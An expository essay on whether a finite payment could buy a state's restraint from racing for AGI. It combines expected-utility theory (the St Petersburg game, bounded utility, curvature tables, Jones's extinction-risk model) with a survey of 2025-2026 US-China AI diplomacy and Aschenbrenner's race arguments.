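# Can a finite payment buy restraint from a state that expects enormous gains from AGI?

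## What it means to pay a state not to race for AGI

A payment for restraint is a bargain in which one or more states offer another state something of value to hold back from building the most advanced AI. Here, the most advanced AI means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence (ASI), which goes far beyond that. Restraint means a state's verified decision to slow down or not to develop AI beyond an agreed level. The decision must be verified because otherwise the buyer has only the seller's promise.

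The buyer might be a rival that fears losing the race, or a coalition of states that have no leading AI laboratories but would still suffer if a hurried project went wrong. The seller gives up its chance of reaching AGI first. Some governments and strategists think that chance is worth more than anything a buyer could offer.

The buyer can offer a transfer or a share. A transfer is a payment in money, technology or guarantees whose size does not depend on how AGI turns out, such as a grant of $500 billion. A share is a claim on a set fraction of whatever AGI yields, such as 5% of all future AGI profits, so its value grows with those gains.

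It also matters whether other states hold back. Under one-sided restraint, the seller stops while its rivals continue, so it gives up the gains it expects from AGI and risks facing a rival that has them. Under mutual restraint, every state stops, and each is compensated partly by the others' restraint. Paying with a share of AGI profits fits awkwardly with mutual restraint, because if nobody builds AGI there are no profits to divide. The share can then only be a claim on a system that the parties build later or build together.

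### A small gamble

Suppose a state has 100 units of wealth. If it races, it is equally likely to win and end with 400 units or to tie with its rival and stay at 100. The expected value of racing is the average of these outcomes weighted by their probabilities, ½ × 400 + ½ × 100 = 250 units.

Whether the state would swap the gamble for a sure 250 depends on how its government values wealth. A utility function describes this by assigning each outcome a number for how much the government values it. If the government values every extra unit equally, the gamble is worth exactly its expected value. If it instead values every doubling equally, going from 100 to 200 units is worth as much to it as going from 200 to 400. Its utility can then be set at 0 for 100 units, 1 for 200 and 2 for 400. Racing has an expected utility of ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, the same as a sure 200 units.

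Those 200 units are the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure outcome that a decision-maker values exactly as much as the gamble. For the government that counts units, the certainty equivalent is 250.

The reservation price is the smallest offer a state would accept for restraint. If holding back leaves the state with its 100 units, this price is the certainty equivalent minus 100, which is 100 units for the government that counts doublings and 150 for the one that counts units.

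Now suppose the restraint is one-sided, and that a state which stops while its rival races on will sink to 50 units. Both reservation prices go up by 50, to 150 and 200. A rival that agrees to stop as well takes those 50 units off the price without handing anything over. (Real losses would be partly losses of security, which are harder to put in units.)

The two governments have required similar payments so far, but the payments differ sharply when the gamble has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average. If we return to mutual restraint and add a 1-in-1,000 chance that AGI leaves the state with 1,000,000 units, trimming the other two chances slightly to make room, the expected value rises from 250 to about 1,250. Four-fifths of that comes from the new outcome. The government that counts units now wants about 1,150 units to hold back, more than eleven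 times everything it owns. The government that counts doublings wants only slightly more than before, because a ten-thousandfold gain is only about 13 doublings. A 1-in-1,000 chance of that gain raises its certainty equivalent from 200 to about 202.

The tail can also continue forever, with a 1-in-a-million chance of a billion units, a 1-in-a-billion chance of a trillion, and so on. Each new outcome adds about 1,000 units to the average, so the average grows without limit. The government that counts units will now refuse every finite transfer, but the one that counts doublings still has a finite price, at least with this series of prizes.

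A transfer of 150 units stays the same however much the winner gains, so it looks small if the gains are enormous, whereas a share of the gains grows with them. A one-tenth share is worth 30 units if the winner goes from 100 to 400 units, and nearly 100,000 if the winner ends with a million. How large a share a state would want is a separate calculation.

### What a buyer could offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, sorts the benefits that states and companies might share with other countries into three groups, according to what the recipient receives. It defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits, whether or not the recipient gives anything back, so it covers more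 than payments for restraint.

One group is the resources used to make AI: computing power, data, technical talent, and information about how developers train their models. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a summary under the same title, give the example of several states jointly running a pool of computing power, much as states pool money for particle physics at CERN. These resources are an odd payment for restraint, because they would help the recipient make what it has promised not to make. Clare, Manning and Dennis raise a similar concern, that sharing resources spreads technology with dangerous as well as civilian uses.

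Another form of payment is access to finished systems through ordinary applications, interfaces that let other software use a model, or models that anyone may download. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, and the leading AI states could finance exports. Access is partly a transfer and partly a share, because a fixed number of subscriptions is formally a transfer but becomes more valuable as the systems improve.

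Another option is to share money. Companies could promise to give away profits above some threshold, governments could pass on part of their tax revenue, or a global fund could buy stakes in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally (one version is called an "AI Growth Bond"). Most of these are shares in the strict sense, since the payout rises and falls with AI profits. Clare and colleagues think money gives recipients the most flexibility, but they expect it to be hard to implement and note that it may do little for countries that want to take part in developing the technology.

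Some advocates of sharing these benefits want faster growth in poorer countries. Others want those countries to have their own AI capabilities and some say in how the technology develops, so that they do not depend on foreign systems. Other motives are geopolitical, such as winning partners away from a competitor or sharing defensive tools that strengthen cybersecurity or detect new pandemics. Two of the geopolitical motives come close to buying restraint. A leading state could make access conditional on the recipient's compliance with safety rules, or it could share benefits so that losing the race seems less bad to other states and they race less recklessly. In the gamble above, the second policy raises the 50 units a state expects if it stops alone, which lowers its reservation price by the same amount.

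The first two motives, however, concern low- and middle-income countries, most of which are not racing for AGI. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted the United States and China as the main frontier states, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates also trying to reach the frontier. A buyer of restraint would have to pay one of these countries, and they already have much of what the catalogue contains.

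Of the five difficulties that the paper raises for benefit sharing in general, two are especially serious when the aim is to pay a state not to race. First, benefits may spread without any policy. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models is falling fast. A benefit that a state would get anyway cannot buy its restraint. Second, a recipient may come to depend on the benefit, which gives the giver power over it. A state that has stopped developing its own frontier AI would be especially vulnerable to this. The other three difficulties are that companies and governments may refuse to share, that wider access may increase some risks, and that rivalry between leading states limits what they will share.

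States already provide benefits of this kind to other states, but for other purposes. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). China stands to gain influence from these partnerships, which do not oblige anyone to refrain from building AGI.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The two states whose restraint would matter most, the United States and China, are talking about AI. President Trump's administration calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, so the term in American documents covers far more than the superintelligence defined above.

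The current talks developed around Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States on 23–25 September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. Each government published a list of results at the end of the visit. The seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets up a regular dialogue on the dangers and promise of AI, with the next session due in November, and a channel for contact between the two countries about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, which Tulsa Today reprinted in *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has nearly the same sentences with "SI" in place of "AI". It also records that the leaders agreed to use "SI", Trump's term, but the Chinese list does not include that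 agreement.

Both lists contain things that could serve as payment. The two governments agreed to tariff reductions for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the American list adds Chinese purchases of at least 10 million metric tons of US coal in 2027 and again in 2028. Neither list makes any of this conditional on what either country does with AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that even for the incident channel, it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other.

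By mid-November the channel was still not working, and officials were relying mostly on direct contact, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the November talks would cover ways for the US and China to warn each other of safety problems and ways to test advanced systems. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

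Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but the article gives no AI terms for it.

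The American record is mostly oral. The White House had released no account of the meeting when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce* shortly afterwards. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The same day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement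 concerns how armies use AI, so either country could honour it while building AGI as fast as it can, and it is therefore not restraint in the sense used here.

Washington tries to slow Chinese AI by restricting access to advanced chips rather than paying for restraint. Days before the summit, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American licence before giving Chinese customers access to such chips (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*). That access would be an obvious thing to offer in exchange for restraint. Trump has talked about selling China older chips, and CNA reports that he suggested more advanced ones could follow in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. He tied the sales to the age of the chips and asked for no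 limit on Chinese AI in return.

Calls for restraint without payment are easier to find than proposals to pay for it. In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, VOA reports. Trump had said in Shenzhen that he opposed any "robust regulation" of the technology.

No payment for restraint appears in the two governments' lists from September, in the Chinese record from Shenzhen, or in the reported remarks of Trump and Bessent afterwards. That had not changed by the start of December, when the news was about trade friction. The Standard's *US warns recent Beijing rules make China 'riskier' for firms* (2026) reported that on 30 November three US government departments and offices warned American companies that new Chinese rules made China riskier for business. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد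 على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and that their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

The bargain is therefore still hypothetical, and a remark Trump made after returning from Shenzhen gives one reason to doubt that either government would accept it. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said, as quoted from CBS News in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If he meant this literally, he sees a prize with no obvious upper limit. This raises the same problem as the fat-tailed gamble, because if the expected prize has no ceiling, it is unclear whether any offer could exceed it.

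## The case that no finite payment is enough

The argument begins with a government that values every additional dollar equally, which economists call linear utility. Suppose its state has a probability p of winning the race, winning is worth V, and a buyer offers a payment T for restraint. If losing the race would leave the state no worse off than holding back, then racing is worth pV, and the government should refuse any T smaller than that. For example, an offer of $1 trillion to a state with a 1% chance of winning fails if winning is worth more than $100 trillion, which is roughly the world's annual output. An offer of $2 trillion fails if winning is worth more than $200 trillion.

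Doubts about winning do little to weaken this reasoning. If a state divides its estimate of p by ten, the prize must be ten times as large to justify the same refusal. People who describe the prize as lasting dominance over every other state can easily value it that much higher.

So for any offer, there is a prize large enough that the state would refuse the offer. This is weaker than the claim that no offer could be enough, because a prize of fixed size has a fixed price, pV, which a rich enough buyer could pay. The stronger claim requires an infinite expected value.

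### The St Petersburg game

Like the gamble with an endless tail of prizes, a much older coin game has an infinite expected value. The Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli devised it in 1713, and his cousin Daniel published the best-known analysis in the proceedings of the St Petersburg academy in 1738. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The bank pays 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The chances of these results are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so the expected value is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows forever.

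A player who maximizes expected units should therefore give up any finite sum to play once, even though half of all games pay only 2 units and seven in eight pay 8 units or less.

The total is infinite only if the bank can pay any prize, however large, and the odds fall no faster than the prizes grow. If the stakes are dollars and the bank can pay at most $70 trillion, the game is worth only $47, because the money runs out after 46 doublings. If each prize were a third as likely as the one before it, instead of half as likely, the game would be worth 4 units.

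### What the loser stands to lose

Most people who make the argument about AGI in public worry more about what happens to the loser than about how rich the winner gets. The best known is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that states with superintelligence will completely dominate states without it.

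Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how decisive a lead in military technology can be. A US-led coalition that was 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that superintelligence could squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. If AI systems speed up AI research, in an "intelligence explosion", he thinks a lead of months might be enough.

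He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained.

A state that falls behind today can spend a large payment on weapons or allies, but if Aschenbrenner is right, nothing the loser of an AGI race could buy would match the winner's forces. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described a milder version of this outcome. In his "eternal 1991", the United States and its allies would permanently keep the kind of lead they had when the Soviet Union collapsed, as Katzke and Futerman (2025) recount in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) warned of the reverse, that American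 economic and military dominance would "evaporate" if China gained a decisive advantage in AI.

The winner could also take back whatever the loser had received. Let q be the chance that the seller faces a winner that does so. A transfer of T is then worth only (1 − q)T to the seller. If the seller wants 100 units for its restraint, it must ask for 200 when q is one half and for 10,000 when q is 99%. When q is 100%, no finite payment is enough even if the prize is modest, so this argument does not depend on the endless list of prizes in the St Petersburg game.

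Even if the winner let the seller keep the payment, the winner's growth could make it trivial. Suppose two economies each produce 100 units a year, and a payment permanently raises the seller's output to 150. If the seller then grows at 3% a year and the winner at 30%, after ten years the seller produces about 200 units and the winner nearly 1,400. The seller is richer than before but no longer the winner's equal, which matters a great deal to governments that measure their security against their rivals.

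All of this assumes that somebody wins. If every state held back, there would be no winner to fear, but Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He contrasts such a treaty with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so that neither could gain much by secretly building more. With AI, a state that broke the agreement and got a few months ahead might win everything. States would then be too tempted to cheat, and too afraid that others would, for the agreement to last.

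### A price that nobody could pay

Even a finite price may be far more than any buyer could pay. Aschenbrenner thinks it plausible that superintelligence could push economic growth into the tens of percent a year. An economy of $30 trillion, about the size of the American one, would produce roughly $1,300 trillion more over ten years if it grew at 30% a year rather than 2%. To a government that values gains in proportion to their size in dollars, a one-in-ten chance of that gain is worth about $130 trillion.

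World output in 2024 was about $110 trillion. The wealthy countries that coordinate their foreign aid through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gave about $212 billion that year, so the price equals roughly 600 years of their aid. The buyer would also compete with private investors. According to Katzke and Futerman, investors promised between $100 billion and $500 billion to Stargate, an American data-centre venture that President Trump backed in January 2025.

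These sums rule out a transfer out of ordinary budgets, but not a share.

### The offer Aschenbrenner would make

Aschenbrenner does propose a payment for restraint, but only once it is clear that the United States will decisively win the race. The United States would then offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence and common safety rules. In return, the United States would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology. His model is the nuclear bargain, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology to states that accepted non-proliferation.

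His plan lowers p, the rival's chance of winning. A rival that gives itself an even chance wants half of V in exchange for stopping. If its chance falls to 1%, it wants only 1% of V, and a modest offer may be enough. The American guarantee also addresses the fear of losing by promising safety from the winner, which money could not buy. He therefore thinks that no payment will work while the race is open, but that an affordable one could work once it is nearly decided.

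The plan is weakest in the period between those two points. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that Aschenbrenner assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then either intimidate Beijing or disarm it at an acceptable cost. Katzke and Futerman argue that if China's planners believed the United States was about to succeed, they would see a choice between accepting permanent subordination and attacking American data centres and chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes. A rival whose chance of winning is collapsing may accept less money to stop, but it also has more reason to fight. Aschenbrenner recognises the danger and hopes that the offer itself would prevent a last-ditch attack. The rival would also have to believe that a state with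 complete dominance would honour its guarantee.

Aschenbrenner has since founded Situational Awareness LP, an AI investment fund that Aalborg University describes as managing over $1.5 billion. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach judges his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls have run counter to the tight security response he expected.

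### What the argument has to assume

A race does not by itself make restraint impossible to buy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the racers' view as a table of payoffs for two states. Each state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone, so racing is the better choice whatever the other state does. If a buyer pays each state slightly more than 2 for holding back, stopping becomes the better choice in both cases, because a state that stops alone gets more than 2 and a state that stops alongside its rival gets more than 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers is meaningful, so the table can't show how large the payment must be. No finite payment would be enough if the gap between racing and stopping were unlimited, but that takes further assumptions.

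The argument from pV assumes that value has no ceiling, so a government never reaches a point where more wealth or power hardly matters to it. It also assumes that the odds do not shrink faster than the claimed prize grows. If they do, each larger prize adds less to the total than the one before, and the total can be finite, as in the altered coin game.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends more on the winner keeping its prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the lead this requires a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". They point out that without it, the losers could resist the winner together and eventually catch up, so the race would have no definite end. But if the lead is permanent, the loser's position may be hopeless even when the prize is finite and the odds are ordinary.

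### Whether governments believe it

Public statements are weak evidence of what governments believe, because officials may exaggerate a race in order to get funding for it, or play down a race they are in. Still, American officials talk far more about winning than Chinese officials do.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race* and called victory for the United States and its allies "imperative". After Shenzhen, Trump repeated his September 2026 remark that whoever wins SI wins. Some American reports and journal articles, which are not government policy, go further. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the government might secure a superintelligence project, describes superintelligence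 as a possible source of "unmatched strategic advantage" for whoever builds and controls it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a US Marine Corps University journal, argues that the "Free World" must win the AGI race.

Chinese plans have concentrated on using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set 2027 and 2030 targets for how widely people and businesses should use it. Rendall and colleagues reported in October 2026 that China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

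The American and Chinese governments have taken nearly the same position on slowing down AI, for different reasons. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that before the September summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted this too. He called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China, which is the reasoning of someone who believes in the race. China's foreign ministry dismissed calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", and Chinese state media called them a "Cold War playbook". These responses express distrust of American motives but are weak evidence of how much Beijing thinks AGI is worth.

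In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own opinion, and the Chinese phrase can also be translated more loosely as "intelligence burst". The article did not call for slowing down. It is better evidence that senior people in the Party worry about losing control of AI than that they expect a decisive advantage from it.

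A government sure of an unlimited prize would hardly let a rival buy the tools to win it, yet the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips and has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing.

The argument also depends on which technology a government has in mind. Aschenbrenner's military claims are about superintelligence, whereas the commission's recommendation was about AGI. Trump adds to the confusion by using "super intelligence" as his word for AI. When Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* explained that he did not mean it in Trump's sense.

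A government can expect great things of AGI and still doubt that superintelligence will soon follow. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they are convinced of AGI but not yet of superintelligence. In August 2026 Yang Yanqing and An Xu wrote in Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* that numerous obstacles remain between the two. Companies and columnists do not speak for the Chinese government, but if its leaders think the same way, the gain they expect is faster growth, which is large but finite. They might then ask little for a promise to stop short of superintelligence, since they would be giving up something they do not expect to get. Katzke and Futerman add that such a promise would be easier to keep because neither economy yet relies on superintelligence.

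This opening may not last. Chinese laboratory leaders now talk openly about AI that improves itself, and Zhipu, a leading company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". A very large offer could itself persuade a doubtful government that AGI is worth pursuing.

For now, some influential Chinese figures oppose some kinds of restraint and accept others. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, rejected a general slowdown and said that "development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He was open to restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and the article mentions no payment he wanted in return.

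## The case that extra wealth and security lose value

The claim that no payment can match a large enough prize assumes that value has no ceiling, but most people do not value money that way. Another 100 ducats make a great difference to someone who owns 100 and almost none to a millionaire. If governments value gains similarly, they may settle for a modest payment even when the expected prize is infinite.

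### From Bernoulli to Arrow

Daniel Bernoulli used this observation to solve the St Petersburg game. In his 1738 paper, translated into English in 1954 as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, he imagines a very poor man with a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average. Bernoulli thinks the poor man would still be wise to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be unwise to refuse it at that price.

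Bernoulli proposed that the value of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already owns. An extra ducat is worth half as much to someone with 200 ducats as to someone with 100. Adding up these values gives the logarithm, which is the utility function of a government that values each doubling of its wealth equally. Bernoulli's version of the St Petersburg game has prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 ducats and so on. Under his rule, the game is worth about 3 ducats to a player who owns 10, about 4 to one who owns 100, and about 6 to one who owns 1,000.

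The poor man's sale resembles a payment for restraint because he swaps a gamble for a sure sum. But whoever buys his ticket can win the 20,000 ducats, while someone who pays for restraint only avoids a race.

Logarithmic utility also limits what a player should stake. On a fair coin toss, a player with 100 units should risk at most 50 to win 100, and at most 99.99 to win a million. Bernoulli wrote that anyone who risks his whole fortune "acts like a simpleton", however large the possible gain.

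Ten years earlier another Swiss mathematician, Gabriel Cramer, had suggested a different solution in a letter that Bernoulli reprints. Cramer thought the huge sum due if the coin first landed heads on the hundredth toss would please him no more than 10 or 20 million ducats would. If he counted every prize above about 17 million ducats as equal to 17 million, the game was worth 13 ducats to him. He admitted that this cap was a simplification, since 100 million ducats give more satisfaction than 10 million, though not ten times as much. Money above the cap adds no value, whereas under Bernoulli's rule extra money always adds some, though less and less.

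This difference became important through the work of the mathematician Karl Menger, son of the economist Carl Menger. He wrote his paper on the game in 1923, but a journal editor refused it for its heavy use of mathematics and it came out only in 1934, according to *Ethics and economics in Karl Menger*. Menger made the prizes grow faster. In a version described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the prizes are 10², 10⁴, 10⁸, 10¹⁶ and so on, each the square of the one before. A player with logarithmic utility values them at 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so each outcome again adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite.

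In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow gave a general method for constructing a game with infinite expected utility. If utility rises without limit, then for every positive whole number n some sum of money has a utility of 2ⁿ. A game that pays each of those sums with probability 1/2ⁿ has infinite expected utility, however slowly the player's utility rises, and only an upper limit on utility rules out such a game.

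In *Menger 1934 revisited*, Peters (2011) argues that Menger was wrong to leave out the price of the ticket. As the price approaches everything the player owns, the logarithm of what remains falls without limit, so there is a finite price at which the player should refuse. But a state that could race for AGI already holds its ticket and would be selling it, not buying it. The state spends none of its own wealth, so no loss offsets the infinite expected gain. If its utility is logarithmic and its prizes grow like Menger's, no finite payment is enough, even if Peters is right about buyers.

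Arrow concluded that a rational person's utility must be bounded, partly because of the paradox and partly because standard theories of rational choice include a continuity axiom. Suppose someone prefers $2 to $1 and prefers some gamble to both. The axiom requires that there be some probability of getting the gamble, with $1 otherwise, that this person values exactly as much as a sure $2. If the gamble has infinite expected utility, no such probability exists, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the gamble is better than $2, and a zero chance leaves only $1. Anyone who accepts the axiom for every possible gamble must therefore have a bounded utility function.

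The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person facing the St Petersburg game might reasonably reject the axiom. The mathematician Robert Aumann pointed out that prizes need not be goods and could be religious or aesthetic experiences, which may not lose value as they accumulate. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gives axioms under which every gamble in the theory has finite expected utility, without requiring a ceiling on utility itself. Arrow acknowledged in 1974 that Menger's result met "a good deal of resistance". One reason was that it rules out logarithmic utility, which economists find very convenient.

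### What a one-in-five chance is worth

Economists usually use a number called curvature, written γ (gamma), to measure how fast extra wealth loses value. When wealth doubles, the value of one more unit is divided by 2^γ. That value stays the same if γ = 0 (linear utility), halves if γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), and falls to a quarter if γ = 2. Utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1.

Suppose a state has wealth of 1. If it races for AGI, it has a 20% chance of ending with 1,000 and otherwise stays at 1.

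With linear utility, the gamble's certainty equivalent is its average, 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1 = 200.8. With logarithmic utility, it is 1,000^0.2, or 3.98. With γ = 2, we can write utility as 1 − 1/wealth, which is 0 at the state's present wealth of 1, 0.5 at twice that wealth and 0.999 at the prize of 1,000. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.2 × 0.999 = 0.1998, the same as that of a sure wealth of 1.25. The reservation price is the certainty equivalent minus present wealth, so the three governments want payments of 199.8, 2.98 and 0.25 respectively.

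The gap widens as the prize grows:

| Prize, as a multiple of present wealth | Certainty equivalent, linear | Logarithmic | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200.8 | 3.98 | 1.25 |
| 1 million | about 200,000 | 15.8 | 1.25 |
| 1 trillion | about 200 billion | 251 | 1.25 |

The first two columns have no ceiling. With γ = 2 no prize can have a utility above 1, so a chance p of winning has an expected utility of at most p, and the certainty equivalent can't exceed 1/(1 − p). For other values of γ above 1, the ceiling is (1 − p) to the power −1/(γ − 1):

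| Chance of winning | Ceiling with γ = 1.3 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.005 |
| 5% | 1.19 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 20% | 2.10 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 10.1 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

Unlike with linear utility, a bigger prize can no longer make up for worse odds. With γ = 2, a country with a 1% chance at the prize wants a payment of about 1% of its wealth to give up that chance, however large the prize is.

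A finite price may still be high. If wealth here means annual output, a state with a $30 trillion economy and a 5% chance of winning wants about $1.6 trillion every year, more than seven times what wealthy OECD countries gave in aid in 2024. With γ = 1.3 and a 50% chance of winning, the state wants nine times its wealth.

Because utility flattens, a state also loses little by taking half of an enormous prize instead of all of it. The engineer Eric Drexler's argument for sharing the gains starts from this point.

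### How fat the tail can be

The gain from AGI could be anywhere from small to enormous. To see whether the price of restraint is still finite, suppose the chance of a gain larger than x falls as x^(−α), where a smaller α means a fatter tail. A gain ten times as large is a tenth as likely if α = 1, as in the St Petersburg game, and about a third as likely if α = 0.5.

If the chance of reaching wealth x falls as x^(−α), the average gain is infinite when α is 1 or less. Expected utility adds up the value of each extra unit of wealth, weighted by the chance of reaching it. If that value falls as x^(−γ), the unit at x contributes an amount proportional to x^(−(α + γ)), so expected utility is finite exactly when α + γ is greater than 1. This holds for every positive α if utility is logarithmic (γ = 1) or γ is above 1. If γ is below 1, α must be greater than 1 − γ.

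A finite payment can buy restraint from a government with logarithmic utility even when its average gain from racing is infinite, but the payment may have to be huge. Suppose racing leaves a state with at least its present wealth of 1, and the chance of ending with more than x is x^(−α). The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed wealth that the state would value as much as racing. With α = 1, it is 2.7 for logarithmic utility and 2 for relative risk aversion of γ = 2. With α = 0.1, it is about 22,000 for logarithmic utility and 11 for γ = 2.

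Menger's game gives infinite expected utility even when utility is logarithmic, because its odds fall more slowly than any x^(−α). To see AGI this way, a planner would need to believe in something like a 10% chance of a thousandfold gain, 5% of a millionfold gain, 2.5% of a trillionfold gain, and so on forever, with the chance only halving each time the gain is squared. Few claims about AGI go that far, so for most tails logarithmic utility is enough to give a government some finite price, though a low price requires γ clearly above 1.

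### Jones's calculation for humanity

The economist Charles Jones applies curvature directly to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*), where he asks how much risk of human extinction is worth taking for faster growth. In his model, a single planner decides for everyone and chooses only how long to use the technology, and nobody buys restraint.

In Jones's simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed 1% or 2% chance of killing everyone. Jones says these figures are "completely made up". The planner should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With a 1% risk, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000,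 roughly six times a person's annual consumption.

The curvature of utility determines how soon that happens. With logarithmic utility, consumption must grow 55-fold for the value of life to rise from six to ten, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. With γ = 2, the value of life rises in step with consumption, so a 57% increase in consumption is enough for the same rise.

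| γ | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, the planner should never start, whichever of these three values γ has. The ratio is then 10 ÷ 2 = 5, which is less than the six that a year of life is already worth. Doubling the uncertain estimate of annual risk therefore removes the willingness to gamble that looks extreme in the table.

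Jones's other model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. Humanity either uses AI, with some chance of immediate extinction, or continues with 2% annual growth without it. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking if AI brings growth of 10% a year, and if it brings a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite at once. He repeats both calculations assuming that AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year.

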